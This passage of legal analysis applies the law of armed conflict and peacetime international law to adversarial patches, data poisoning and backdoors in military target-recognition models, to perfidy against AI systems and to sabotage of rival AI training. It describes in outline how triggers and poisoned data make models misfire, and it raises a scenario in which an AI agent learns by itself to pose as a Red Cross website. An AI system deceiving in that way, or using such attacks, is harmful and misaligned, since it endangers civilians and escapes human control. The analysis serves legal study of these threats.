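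Boothby's distinction depends partly on the defender's motive. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, an analysis of hypothetical missile strikes, gives motive less weight, so even a diversion meant to save lives can be an attack. In one example, a defender hacks an incoming missile to protect its own civilians and sends it back into a neighbourhood of the state that fired it. CCDCOE calls this a new and unlawful attack. Van Benthem's *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021) likewise argues that sending a missile back at the adversary is an attack. The defender cannot rely on its duty to protect its own people, because that duty requires only feasible measures, and CCDCOE would not call a measure feasible if it broke another rule.

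The answer changes if the missile lands on the defender's own side. Additional Protocol I defines an attack as violence "against the adversary", so CCDCOE concludes that a state does not carry out an attack by diverting a missile into a neighbourhood it controls. Human rights law still applies, and deliberately diverting the missile onto those residents would violate their right to life. This matters for drones because B's drones would often fly over land that A holds. If A misdirects one into one of its own villages, the detailed rules on attacks may not bind A.

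If two states are still struggling for control of a weapon when it crashes into civilians, the Oslo Manual's commentary says it may be impossible to hold either responsible. CCDCOE would look more closely at the facts and hold a defender at least partly responsible if it could predict that the struggle would put its own civilians in greater danger.

### What the interfering party is trying to achieve

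Kwik proposes identifying the attacker by what the interfering party intends or foresees. The framework starts with the party's purpose because the same sticker or corrupted dataset can serve several purposes.

Party A may want party B's autonomous weapon to hit B's own forces, for example by making it classify B's tanks as A's. A is clearly the attacker in this case because it intends violence against the enemy. B's tanks are lawful targets, so turning the weapon on them may be lawful, but A must verify what the weapon will hit and consider any civilians nearby. If A controls the timing, it may have to wait until those civilians have left.

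A may instead want the weapon to hit civilians. If a gun guarding B's base shoots villagers, the local population could turn against B, and the public reaction could force B to withdraw a whole fleet of otherwise reliable weapons. A intends the violence here too, so it is the attacker. It has also broken the prohibition on attacking civilians and may have committed a war crime, even though B's gun fired the shots.

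Often A would not care what the weapon hit as long as it missed A's troops. Kwik compares this to Britain's false intelligence reports in the Second World War, which led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Britain presumably wanted only to draw the bombs away from their intended targets. Even so, under Kwik's framework, A becomes the attacker if it can foresee death, injury or damage, whether to B's forces or to civilians. Making a drone detect nonexistent tanks may endanger nobody in an empty field but many people in a city. CCDCOE's reasoning would give a different result in the British case, because the civilians were Britain's own, so the deception was not an attack on the adversary.

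A may also want the weapon to overlook its targets. This usually makes the weapon less violent, so the interference is harder to call an attack. One could argue that it is still an attack if it seriously impairs B's military operations. Kwik mentions this broad reading but does not insist on it, and points out that the reading would rarely burden A, because a weapon that does not fire poses little extra risk to civilians.

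Finally, A may want the weapon to make more mistakes of any kind. This is technically easier than producing a particular mistake, and it may be enough to make B lose faith in the weapon and withdraw it. Whether A becomes the attacker depends on how much A can foresee. If B uses an automatic gun to protect convoys against ambushes, and A's interference makes the gun less accurate only in towns, A can foresee that it may shoot civilians. If A does not know where B will use the weapon, A probably cannot foresee any particular harm.

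Even when A is not the attacker, it must take constant care and respect the basic rule of distinction. In Kwik's view, A may not trigger an error that will obviously make B's weapon attack indiscriminately in a crowded street. But A has no duty to weigh less obvious civilian harm against its military advantage.

### Backdoors, poisoning and the break with the Oslo Manual

Kwik considers backdoors the form of tampering most likely to count as an attack. A chooses the trigger and decides when and where to show it to the weapon. If A displays it while B's drone passes over B's own column, A knows fairly precisely what will happen. One trigger could briefly affect a whole fleet running the same model.

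Ordinary poisoning gives A much less control. Suppose A corrupts B's model so that it fires more readily, but B will not field it until next month. A does not know where or against whom B will use it, or whether B's testers will reject it first. Kwik thinks the harm is then too abstract to count as foreseeable, and that A cannot reasonably be expected to assess proportionality for hypothetical missions. A might still breach its duty of constant care. The uncertainty is greater if A poisoned the data before the war, when peacetime rules governed its conduct.

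Poisoning can still be an attack. If A knows that B retrains its drones every night and sends them over the same town every morning, A can foresee the consequences much better. The delay between the tampering and the strike matters mainly because it usually makes the result harder to predict and gives B time to find the fault.

Kwik disagrees with the Oslo Manual about cases where the party interfering with the weapon (A) does not intend indiscriminate strikes but can foresee them. The manual leaves the attacker's duties with the party deploying the weapon (B), while Kwik would place them on A, because even a careful deployer may be unable to detect a hidden pattern before the weapon misfires. Under the manual's approach, B would then have duties it could not carry out in practice, while A would have no duty to weigh a danger it knew about.

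That reasoning is persuasive for hidden patterns, but a test based only on foreseeability would cover many more cases. Kwik treats smoke that blinds a guided bomb as another way of making a weapon err. A tank crew that lays smoke beside a village can foresee that the bomb may hit a house, yet smoke is a long-established countermeasure, and few commanders would think that using it meant attacking the village. B can usually see or expect smoke and plan its strike accordingly. Kwik's reasoning therefore better supports a narrower rule, under which A takes on the attacker's duties only for tampering that B could not reasonably detect.

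### What the deployer still owes

Even if A becomes an attacker, B must keep checking that its weapon is reliable and intervene if the weapon starts to endanger civilians. Kwik suggests that a deployer who releases badly poisoned weapons could be responsible for an indiscriminate attack.

B is responsible only for tampering it can foresee and identify. Before fielding a new weapon, a party to Additional Protocol I must review whether its use would be lawful. A backdoor can go undetected in an honest review, so Kwik would judge B by how it built and tested the model. B is easier to blame if it collected images from unverified public sources than if a skilled enemy broke into a well-protected dataset. Military developers sometimes take such risks, as when the Pentagon used gig-economy workers to label data for a drone project.

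The duty may also include protecting weapons against hacking. CCDCOE argues that the feasible precautions an attacker must take could include securing a missile's control system as far as is realistic, though it acknowledges that states have not expressly accepted such an obligation. The argument has some force, since a state that launches a weapon its enemy can easily redirect has created a danger to civilians it could have reduced. But no army can make a weapon impossible to hack, so a successful intrusion would not by itself show that B had been careless.

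### Proving what A knew

A is unlikely to reveal what it knew or wanted. Boothby concedes that such intent will be hard to establish. Kwik would infer it from technical evidence, much as criminal courts infer a defendant's state of mind from the facts. A backdoor would be especially strong evidence, because a trigger that makes a weapon fire on its owner's tanks is unlikely to exist by accident.

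Investigators would need access to the weapon, which B normally holds, and A may have removed the sticker or banner before they arrive. B should therefore keep records and examine its weapons after an incident. But B has an incentive to blame tampering when a drone it trained badly fails, and it might not show its logs to outsiders during a war.

Foreseeability is easier to prove than intention. A court can ask what a reasonable commander would have expected from handing out handbags that a drone would mistake for rifles, without establishing what A's commander hoped would happen. This gives Kwik's approach a practical advantage over the Oslo Manual, which treats intended and merely foreseen indiscriminate strikes differently. The advantage matters less to the commanders for whom Kwik mainly offers the framework, because they want to obey the law and already know their own intentions.

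### Ruses, perfidy, emblems and human shields

Stopping B's drone from firing may be as useful to A as redirecting it. The law has long allowed armies to deceive each other in this way. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I permits ruses of war and gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. A manual on air and missile warfare, which Kwik cites, adds false electronic, optical and acoustic signals, a description that fits many adversarial inputs.

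A ruse becomes unlawful if it abuses the law's own protections. Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means inviting the adversary's confidence that the law entitles someone to protection, with intent to betray it. Soldiers violate this rule if they pretend to surrender and then kill the troops who come to take them prisoner. Price (2020), in *Perfidy in Cyberspace*, notes that the United States and most of the Tallinn experts do not apply the prohibition to capture.

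The rule on recognised emblems, such as the red cross and the flag of truce, is stricter because misusing one is a violation even if it harms nobody. Price, a US Marine Corps lawyer, gives the example of an army that sends soldiers forward under a white flag only to delay the enemy. Nobody is killed or injured, so the army has not violated the rule against perfidy, but it has still misused the flag.

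This rule settles a case that writers on machine perfidy often find difficult. Boothby imagines a weapon that holds fire when it detects a white flag, and an enemy who exploits this to attack. The enemy has misused a real flag of truce, whether or not a machine can believe that someone is surrendering. Signs that only a machine can read raise harder cases. Price discusses a sticker that an autonomous weapon classifies as a red cross although people see no cross in it. The Tallinn experts could not agree even on whether a false email from an address at the Red Cross's domain misuses the emblem when the email does not display it.

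Human shielding means using protected people to deter an attack on a military target. Suppose A causes B's drone to falsely detect dozens of civilians on the roof of an empty command post, and the drone cancels its strike because the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Kwik is inclined to think this is not human shielding, since A has not put any civilians in danger, but accepts that the opposite is arguable. Kwik's view seems right, because the prohibition on human shielding protects real people from being placed in the line of fire. If A used the pause to kill B's soldiers, perfidy would be the more serious question, since the drone held fire only because the law required it.

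### Whether a machine's confidence can be betrayed

If a drone decides on its own to hold fire, the party that tricked it may not have deceived any human. The Tallinn Manual's experts disagreed about a similar case, in which an enemy's pacemaker accepts malware as a genuine update and the malware kills him without his ever seeing it. Most of the experts considered this perfidy. The others thought that the confidence betrayed by perfidy "presupposes human involvement".

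Price agrees with the minority, mainly because of the wording. Article 37 refers to killing, injuring or capturing an adversary, and an object cannot be killed or injured. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime requires the perpetrator to invite the confidence or belief of "one or more persons", and American military commissions apply similar wording. A pacemaker that accepts an update is only following its programming, not judging anyone's legal status.

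One objection is that the result can then depend on a trivial detail. The killing is perfidious if the pacemaker's owner has to tap a button to accept the update, but not if the device accepts it automatically. Price admits that this looks arbitrary but replies that the rule exists so that enemies can still trust each other's communications about surrender and protection, and so that soldiers can respect protected people without fearing a trap. Deceiving a pacemaker does not damage that trust, and the rule is not meant to save officers whom the enemy may lawfully kill.

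Price also compares computer systems with military passwords. The law lets an army use its enemy's passwords because armies can be expected to guard their own. This comparison works for the pacemaker but less well for a drone that spares medics. An army protects itself by guarding its passwords, but the drone's ability to recognise a medic protects the medic, who belongs to the other side or to an aid organisation and has no control over the drone's security.

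For some years, specialists in military AI mostly shared Price's conclusion. In 2024, Kwik preferred to read "adversary" as referring to a human, but accepted that one could treat the machine as an extension of its user's will. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, thought it very difficult, if not impossible, to deceive an autonomous AI in the sense of Article 37, because current systems cannot form beliefs. Velenczei thought the case would be easier to make if a human operated the system remotely, because A would then be deceiving that person through the machine.

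Both have since taken the opposite position. *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2026), by Samuel White, Kwik and Velenczei, describes a convoy of uncrewed vehicles that sends out humanitarian identification codes and moves like a medical evacuation. An enemy surveillance system classifies it as medical, and a second system withholds fire. The convoy then launches armed drones and kills some of the defenders.

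White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that feigning protected status to deceive an enemy AI system is already perfidy under Article 37. They ask whether the false signal caused the system to act as the law requires, regardless of whether the system believed anything. Under their definition, one side imitates a sign of protected status, aims the deception at the enemy's AI system, causes that system to hold back, and exploits this to harm people. The humans who design or direct the deception must intend to exploit the law's protections, so the state of mind of a machine on the deceiving side does not matter either.

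The best argument against the narrower reading is that it would put the side that follows the law at a disadvantage. The more reliably B's drones spare medics, the more easily A can exploit them by imitating medics. If the law allowed this, B would have a reason to make its drones ignore signs of medical status, which would endanger real medics. Software makes the problem worse because an army can copy a successful deception to all its vehicles at once.

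Price argued in 2020 that armies might refuse to use weapons that are good at recognising civilians if an enemy could freely exploit that ability. Price proposed extending the rule on emblems to images that only a machine would read as an emblem, while leaving the rule on perfidy unchanged. This would cover the invisible red cross, but it would not clearly cover White, Kwik and Velenczei's example of apparently random radio noise that makes a system report a medical convoy, since the noise need not resemble any emblem.

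The broader reading fits the rule's purpose better, at least for weapons that make decisions their users would otherwise make. B's commander has told the drone to spare medics, and A uses that instruction against B's troops. But the words "one or more persons" could prevent the International Criminal Court from convicting A's commander if no human relied on the deception. States might therefore accept that Article 37 prohibits machine-to-machine perfidy before courts can punish individuals for it.

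A prosecutor would also have to prove intent. White, Kwik and Velenczei expect some states to claim that their AI learned the deception by itself. They leave that situation largely outside their definition, which covers only deliberate human conduct. It is unclear how far ordinary electronic warfare can go before it becomes perfidy, particularly when the signal means nothing to a human observer.

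### What a digital emblem would change

An AI system might learn to use false signals without being instructed to. Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025) summarises a warning by Kwik and Adriaan Wiese that an AI agent defending a military network could learn that attackers stop when it poses as a Red Cross website. The agent might start posing as one before its human supervisors noticed. The rule against perfidy is hard to apply here because no human intended the betrayal and the deception may not injure anyone. The rule on emblems is more relevant, but the agent might imitate the website's technical features without displaying a red cross.

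The ICRC is leading work on a digital emblem, a machine-readable mark for the servers and other digital assets of medical units. Liivoja, writing for the Lieber Institute, reports that the project has focused on a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem. CCDCOE's Crossed Swords exercise tested it in 2025, and work on real-world testing and adoption began in July 2026. Attackers must be able to check for the emblem undetected, because detection might reveal a planned operation. Medical units must be able to switch the emblem off when displaying it would put them at greater risk.

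States could adopt the digital emblem through a new protocol to the Geneva Conventions or by revising Annex I of Additional Protocol I, which covers the signals that medical services use. The second has a simpler procedure. Article 38 already forbids the improper use of signals that the Protocol provides for, so adding the digital emblem to the annex would make it much clearer that copying the emblem is unlawful. Nobody would need to decide whether the computer that read the false emblem had placed any confidence in it.

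The emblem would not extend legal protection to anyone new. Only medical units and personnel that the law of armed conflict recognises could use it, which excludes some medical facilities and many humanitarian organisations. It would help A identify the hospital's servers in B's data centre if the hospital qualified, but it would do little for a medic in a field, whom a drone has to recognise with its camera. It also would not stop A from designing a pattern that makes the drone falsely detect a medic without copying any emblem.

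### Deceiving B's drone

In the first version of the case, A's soldiers wear a patch on their uniforms that prevents B's recognition model from detecting them. B's drone flies over them and reports an empty field. This is a form of camouflage and a lawful ruse, because A has not suggested that its soldiers have any right to protection. A may use the opportunity to ambush B's troops.

Even if loss of functionality can make an operation an attack, as some states hold, B would have a weak argument that the patch is one. The drone still works and recognises everything else. B may have to retrain the model, but ordinary camouflage also forces an enemy to adapt. The main legal risk for A is an unintended effect on civilians. If the pattern resembles a common fabric, the drone may also overlook civilians who wear it, and B may strike a tank without knowing that they are beside it. A should take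 this into account under its duty of constant care.

In the second version, the patch makes the model label the soldiers as medics, and B's drone holds fire because it is instructed to spare medical personnel. The patch does not look like a red cross to a human. The table covers the case where A intended to produce this label and exploit it.

| What happens after the deception | Only human confidence counts | A machine's reliance also counts |
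|---|---|---|
| A's soldiers walk past and harm nobody | Not prohibited as perfidy | Not prohibited as perfidy |
| They destroy the drone but harm nobody | Not prohibited as perfidy | Not prohibited as perfidy |
| The drone holds fire by itself, and they kill B's troops | Not prohibited as perfidy | Prohibited |
| B's operator sees the label and cancels the strike, and they kill B's troops | Prohibited | Prohibited |

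If the patch contained a visible red cross, A would break the rule on emblems in all four situations. If only the model could detect a red cross in it, the result would depend on whether states accepted something like Price's extension of that rule.

A might say that it only wanted to hide its soldiers and did not know which label the model would produce. This is often plausible, because someone who deceives a model from outside may see only that the weapon did not fire. Kwik therefore finds intent to abuse the law easier to establish when A deliberately produces a protected label. But if A has copied B's weights, it can test the patch on the model before giving it to its soldiers. Test records showing the label "medic" would make A's claim of ignorance very hard to believe.

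## Sabotage and threats of sabotage in peacetime

Developers usually collect the data for a military AI model, and train the model, long before the war in which an army uses it. The law of armed conflict does not apply at that stage. Suppose States A and B are at peace, and B is training a target-recognition model. If A corrupts the training data now, it does not have to ask whether the data is a military objective, or weigh civilian harm under the proportionality rule. Samuel White of the National University of Singapore, writing for the Lieber Institute, thinks this gap in time both attracts states to data poisoning and makes it hard to regulate.

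A still has to follow the rules that govern states in peacetime. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force, customary law prohibits coercive intervention, and many states believe that a cyber operation can violate another state's sovereignty. Governments disagree about whether these rules are enough for cyberspace. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher 2026), a chapter on UN talks that ran from 2021 to 2025, describes how some states, including Russia and Iran, wanted new binding rules, while others, including Australia and Switzerland, thought existing law was enough. According to an EU statement of July 2026, more than 100 states have published positions "individually or collectively". But the 55 members of the African Union share a single text, so the number of governments that have explained their own views in detail is much smaller.

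### Whether sabotage could start an armed conflict

If A's sabotage began an armed conflict, the law of armed conflict would apply. Under the *Tadić* test, an armed conflict exists whenever states resort to armed force against each other, which is a fairly low threshold. Malware that burned down B's data centre could plausibly meet it, since few lawyers would hesitate if a missile had started the same fire. Deleting B's model weights looks much less like armed force. In 2013 the Tallinn Manual's experts could not agree whether even Stuxnet, malware that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, had done enough damage to start an armed conflict.

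Press coverage of the manual sometimes confused the start of an armed conflict with an "armed attack" under the Charter. Salon's *Stuxnet attack was "act of force," say NATO researchers* (2013), relaying a report by Wired, linked the start of hostilities to an armed attack. That term determines whether the victim may use force in self-defence, and most lawyers reserve it for fairly serious violence. A brief border clash might not amount to an armed attack, but the Geneva Conventions could still apply to it.

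A very low threshold would protect B's civilians under the targeting rules sooner, but it would also make it easier for governments to say they were at war. In an interview with the University of Virginia School of Law, where he teaches, Paul Stephan questions the assumption that lawyers can extend the rules on how to fight to cyber operations without also extending the rules on when states may fight.

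### Use of force and the Stuxnet precedent

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter applies to any use of force, regardless of the weapon, as the International Court of Justice (1996) confirmed in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The Tallinn Manual compares the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of physical operations that count as force. Its experts found no well-defined threshold, but they agreed, in a passage quoted by SecurityWeek, that an operation that harms people or damages objects is a use of force.

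The Stuxnet malware attacked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and, by one estimate, set the nuclear programme back three years. Most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted a role. Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013) that the experts all considered Stuxnet an act of force but disagreed about whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack.

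According to Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024), however, no government has ever asserted that Stuxnet was a use of force. This silence is hard to interpret. Iran may not have wanted to advertise the damage or come under pressure to retaliate, and other governments may have wanted to keep similar operations available to themselves. The experts' reasoning is still persuasive, because the centrifuges broke just as they would have if a saboteur had used a hammer, but little state practice supports it.

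The precedent would apply fairly directly if A's malware made B's cooling system fail until the chips burned. It offers much less guidance on deleted weights or a spoiled training run, which involve no physical damage. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, reports that a growing number of states, including New Zealand and Costa Rica, accept that non-physical harm can be force if it is comparable to the harm from a physical attack. Buchan agrees, and would include operations that impair a system's functions or that alter or delete data. Australia's position, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Use of force*, refers to damage to a state's "critical infrastructure and/or functioning".

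Norway says that digital sabotage of a country's banking system may be a use of force because of its economic effects. Buchan counts Denmark, France and the Netherlands among the states that take a similar view, but considers the view too broad because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter is meant to prohibit violence. Denmark also defines "attack" narrowly in wartime. If state A deleted the weights of an AI system on which state B's economy depended, Denmark might call the deletion a use of force in peacetime, but under its definition of "attack", most of the targeting rules would not apply to the same deletion in war.

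Scholars also disagree about whether minor force counts. Some apply Article 2(4) to any force, while Buchan would require a certain seriousness, judged by factors such as the operation's duration, its target and the damage it did. On Buchan's approach, destroying the only copy of weights that took B months to train could be force, whereas a six-hour interruption almost certainly would not be. Governments tried and failed to settle the threshold at the UN. Gronke and Steinbrecher record that Brazil, Finland, the Netherlands and Britain wanted the talks' final report to include specific wording on the threshold, while Israel and Russia resisted.

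### Coercive intervention

An operation that is not a use of force may still be an unlawful intervention. The International Court of Justice has held that an unlawful intervention must be coercive and must concern matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself, which lawyers call its *domaine réservé*. The target state's decision to develop military AI is normally such a matter, so the dispute is usually about whether the operation is coercive.

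Coercion, defined narrowly, means pressing a government to change its mind. A secretly spoiled training run does not do this, because the target state's engineers will blame themselves and try again. Under a broader definition, a state also coerces another by taking away its ability to carry out a choice it was free to make. A spoiled run could qualify under this definition, particularly if it crippled a national programme and not just one company's product. States have not settled on either definition, and there are few public cases to guide them.

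### The disputed rule of sovereignty

Every government accepts that states are sovereign, but they disagree about whether sovereignty is itself a rule that a cyber operation can break or only a principle behind other rules such as non-intervention. Britain holds the second view. Lawfare traces this position through official statements from 2018 to 2022 and notes its consequences for intelligence and offensive cyber operations. If sovereignty is not a separate rule, a British operation that is neither force nor coercive intervention faces one fewer legal obstacle. Britain partly makes up for this by interpreting non-intervention broadly.

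The African Union takes nearly the opposite position, treating any unauthorised entry by a state into computer systems on another state's territory as unlawful. The Tallinn Manual takes a middle position, under which an operation is unlawful if it causes physical damage or loss of functionality, or interferes with functions that belong to government, such as running elections. Lawfare points out that this leaves operations with lesser effects unregulated, and that Japan relies on this gap for its programme of entering and neutralising hostile computers abroad.

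The table applies the rules on force and sovereignty to four things A might do to B in peacetime.

| A's operation | Use of force? | Sovereignty, Tallinn approach | Sovereignty, African Union approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | No | Probably no violation | Violation |
| Deleting the only copy of the weights | Only on the broader view, and if serious enough | Arguable, because the model stops working | Violation |
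| Publishing misleading images for B to collect | Unlikely, unless A can foresee serious harm | Doubtful | Doubtful, because A enters no system in B |
| Overheating the servers until they burn | Yes, if serious enough | Violation | Violation |

A gains a legal advantage by leaving bad image data where B will find it. A never enters B's networks, so even a state with a strict view of sovereignty would have to object to the consequences rather than to an intrusion. B's systems also keep working when they ingest the images.

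### Countermeasures

A state that has suffered an unlawful act may sometimes respond with a countermeasure, an act that would otherwise be unlawful. The countermeasure must aim to make the wrongdoer stop or repair the harm. It must also be proportionate, avoid the use of force and be reversible as far as possible.

B does nothing unlawful to A merely by training a powerful model, so A has no grounds for countermeasures. If B had hacked A's hospitals, A could call on B to stop and then block B's access to B's training servers until the hacking ended. Blocking access is reversible and gives B a reason to comply. Data poisoning is a poor countermeasure because developers may never be able to remove its effects from a model, and it gives B no reason to comply if B does not know about it.

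If A wanted only to punish B, it could not lawfully bomb the data centre either. The International Court of Justice noted in 1996 that armed reprisals in peacetime "are considered to be unlawful".

### Corn and Jensen's case for lawful sabotage

Two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, have used these rules to argue that the United States could lawfully sabotage some of China's AI development. They made the argument in a 2023 book chapter, *“Attacking” Big Data*, and summarised it in the 2024 Articles of War post. They say they are not recommending such operations.

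They argue that China's mass data collection gives it an advantage in the AI race, and that poisoning that data could offset the advantage without physical destruction. Their first legal premise is that such poisoning is unlikely to be a use of force, in which case the United States would not need to justify it as self-defence.

To decide whether sabotage is a prohibited intervention, Corn and Jensen look mainly at the outcome the saboteur intends. They place little weight on the act of corrupting data or on whether the data is public or private. An operation may be coercive if it is meant to dictate China's actions or deprive China of a protected prerogative, but they think a carefully designed one might do neither. They also find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, and compare it to espionage in this respect. They conclude that international law would not bar precise operations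 that stay below the threshold of force and are not coercive.

The premise about force is sound for poisoning that only delays research. It is weaker if the corrupted model will control vehicles, hospital equipment or weapons, because physical harm may come later. The precision that Corn and Jensen assume is also hard to achieve when, as White points out, military and civilian systems share datasets.

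Their treatment of intervention is more open to challenge. China has publicly announced that it intends to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the sabotage would be meant to stop it. On the broader reading of coercion, the more effective an operation is, and so the more useful to the United States, the harder it is to defend legally. A poisoned dataset that wastes a few weeks might be defensible, but one that keeps China from ever catching up would deprive it of a choice about its own economy and defence.

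The comparison with espionage depends on how a state understands sovereignty. For Britain, the absence of a specific prohibition is nearly decisive. A government that shares the African Union's view would answer that the prohibition already exists and that the saboteur breaks it on entering the network. Corn and Jensen mention Germany's 1916 bombing of an American munitions depot at Black Tom in New York harbour, and doctored software that the United States passed to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. These examples show that states commit sabotage in peacetime, but they do not resolve the disagreement because they do not show that states think it lawful. Governments that act in secret rarely give legal reasons for what they do.

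Corn and Jensen make a good case that some sabotage of AI data would be lawful under the narrower interpretations of force, coercion and sovereignty. Under the broader interpretations, little would be lawful except minor interference that does not involve breaking into another state's systems.

### Self-defence and bids for superintelligence

Sabotage that does amount to force needs a justification. If B has not consented and the Security Council has not authorised it, A must rely on self-defence, which Article 51 of the Charter permits "if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice requires the response to be necessary and proportionate to the attack. The defending state must also report its measures to the Security Council immediately.

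B might invoke the right of self-defence in response to A's sabotage. If A's malware started a fire that killed fifty people, B would have a strong argument that it had suffered an armed attack. If A only deleted files, B would find it much harder to justify firing missiles in response. Hines, in *Reinterpreting the Legality of Forcible Self-Defence in Response to Non-Kinetic Cyber Attacks*, finds no consensus on how Articles 2(4) and 51 apply to cyber operations, and finds the most uncertainty about operations without physical effects. Stephan, in the University of Virginia's *Big Data and War*, proposes that states agree never to use armed force in response to an operation against data unless the operation directly causes physical injury to people or property.

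A would be claiming self-defence against an attack that has not happened yet. Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may use force before an armed attack begins if the attack is imminent, for example if the enemy is fuelling missiles and has ordered their launch. Far fewer accept a right to use force against a danger that might develop in a few years. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, it argued that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a violation of the Charter.

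In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that pursuing AI dominance "can be considered an act of war", and that threatening to sabotage such a project is self-defence and not aggression. This claim would greatly extend self-defence. They work at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and are defending Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) under which states would meet bids for AI dominance with "preventive sabotage". In their view, a state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at almost every cognitive task, might develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and the rivals could not trust it to hold back.

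The UN Charter requires an armed attack for self-defence and does not use the category "act of war". Training a model is not an armed attack, just as building a missile factory is not. Corn and Jensen, who are fairly willing to permit sabotage, conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe a rival's superintelligence as an "imminent threat", but they show at most that a capability is imminent. A would also need evidence that B intended to attack with it, and general distrust between rivals is not evidence of that. Replying to a critic, they say that most projections put the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years, leaving rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. That would also leave time for negotiations, inspections or an appeal to the Security Council,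 so A would struggle to show that force was necessary.

Some lawyers judge imminence less by how soon an attack will come than by whether the victim will have another chance to defend itself. This test considerably strengthens Hendrycks and Khoja's argument. If B had announced that it would use superintelligence to disarm A, and A could stop the project only this month, it would make little sense for A to wait for B to launch an attack. But the argument would then rest on B's declared plan to attack, and it would not cover every state that tries to build the most capable AI.

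They also warn that a superintelligence might escape its developer's control and endanger everyone. Such an accident would not be an armed attack by B. The plea of necessity seems a better fit. It can excuse an unlawful act that is a state's only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. Most lawyers do not think necessity can excuse aggressive force, so A might invoke it for deleting files but not for bombing a building.

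Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that few people currently regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. International law can change in this way, but predicting that states will accept a new justification for force does not make that justification valid now. Their comparison with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme has the same limitation, because it shows what a powerful state was prepared to do but not that other states accepted its legal reasons.

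### When a threat to disable a training run is unlawful

Article 2(4) prohibits threats as well as force, which matters for any policy that relies on warning a rival in advance. The main authority is the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which does not bind states but carries great weight. The Court held that threatening force is illegal whenever using it would be. One of its examples was threatening force to make a state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths".

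Suppose state A announces that it will bomb state B's data centre if B lets AI systems conduct AI research without human supervision. Bombing is a use of force, and A could not justify it as self-defence because automated research is not an armed attack. The announcement is therefore an unlawful threat, even if B complies and A never carries it out. It is also close to the Court's example, since A is threatening force to control B's technology policy.

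State A might reply that nuclear powers have threatened one another for decades. The International Court of Justice declined to pronounce on nuclear deterrence as a policy, but it explained that a state may declare its readiness to use force if that use of force would comply with the UN Charter. Nuclear powers usually say that they would use their weapons in self-defence against an attack, whereas A would be threatening force in response to research.

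A could threaten something milder, such as corrupting the training run without damaging any equipment. If this is not force, Article 2(4) does not prohibit the threat. But announcing the threat makes it much harder for A to comply with the rule on intervention. A could argue that secret sabotage put no pressure on B's government, but saying "stop this programme or we will ruin it" shows that A wants to dictate B's decision. Corn and Jensen's argument therefore gives limited support to a policy of deterrence, because deterrence requires the saboteur to reveal the purpose that could make its operation coercive.

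Vague warnings are harder to assess. Hendrycks and Khoja see some ambiguity as useful, and A might say only that it will "not stand by" if B crosses a line. The Court recognised that whether such a signal is a threat depends on various factors. If A had recently bombed another country's data centre, B could reasonably interpret the phrase as a threat of force. B might have less reason to interpret it that way if A usually responded to such disputes with sanctions.

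A could also communicate a threat through its actions, by placing inactive malware in B's data centre. Buchan argues that states do not in practice treat merely placing such software as a use of force, though it may be an unlawful threat. A threat requires a state to show an intention to use force, so code that A hopes B will never find is unlikely to qualify. If A lets B discover, during a crisis, code that could burn out the servers, B has much better grounds for calling it a threat.

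A could lawfully warn instead that if B launches an armed attack, A will disable the data centres that support the attack, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This would deter B from attacking A, but not from building a powerful model.

### Data poisoned in peace, harm done in war

Suppose A plants misleading vehicle images in peacetime. Two years later, A and B are at war, and B's drones mistake buses for military trucks because they learned from those images. White, writing for the Lieber Institute, argues that the law of armed conflict governs B's use of the drones but not A's earlier tampering. An armed conflict triggers that law, and later harm does not make it apply retroactively.

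Older forms of sabotage rarely caused this problem. If an agent contaminates the fuel of an armoured vehicle, the engine soon fails and few civilians suffer. White thinks human rights law could restrict some poisoning that foreseeably affects civilians. But its obligations apply only to a limited extent outside a state's territory and are designed to protect individuals, so they would leave much tampering with military systems unrestricted.

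The gap is smaller if A has to act again during the war. Ordinary poisoning requires no further action, but A must display a trigger to activate a backdoor it planted in peacetime. Displaying the trigger during the war is a wartime operation, so A must follow the wartime rules.

The Charter's prohibition on force may also cover some of these cases, because it applies in peacetime and depends on an act's effects. Buchan asks whether the harm would have happened without the act, and whether the link between the two is close enough for legal responsibility. States describe the second test differently. Norway looks for directness, the United States for effects that "proximately result" from the operation, and Australia, New Zealand and the African Union for effects that a state could expect.

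Buchan prefers a test of reasonable foreseeability, because a directness test would exclude knock-on effects and proximity is too vague to apply consistently. Foreseeability suits data poisoning best, since the poisoned data always causes harm through someone else's model. If A designed the images to make B's weapons fire on buses, A could foresee deaths, and the two-year delay would not excuse it. But if A only made the model slightly less accurate and expected B's testers to reject it, the later deaths might be too unpredictable to meet the test.

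Most scholars believe that a state must also intend to use force to violate Article 2(4), and those who have examined the question closely tend to require hostile intent towards the particular victim. On that view, if A's images reached a carmaker in State C and caused fatal crashes there, A would not have used force against C. Buchan rejects the requirement, partly because it would leave states like C unprotected, and would hold A responsible if the crashes were reasonably foreseeable.

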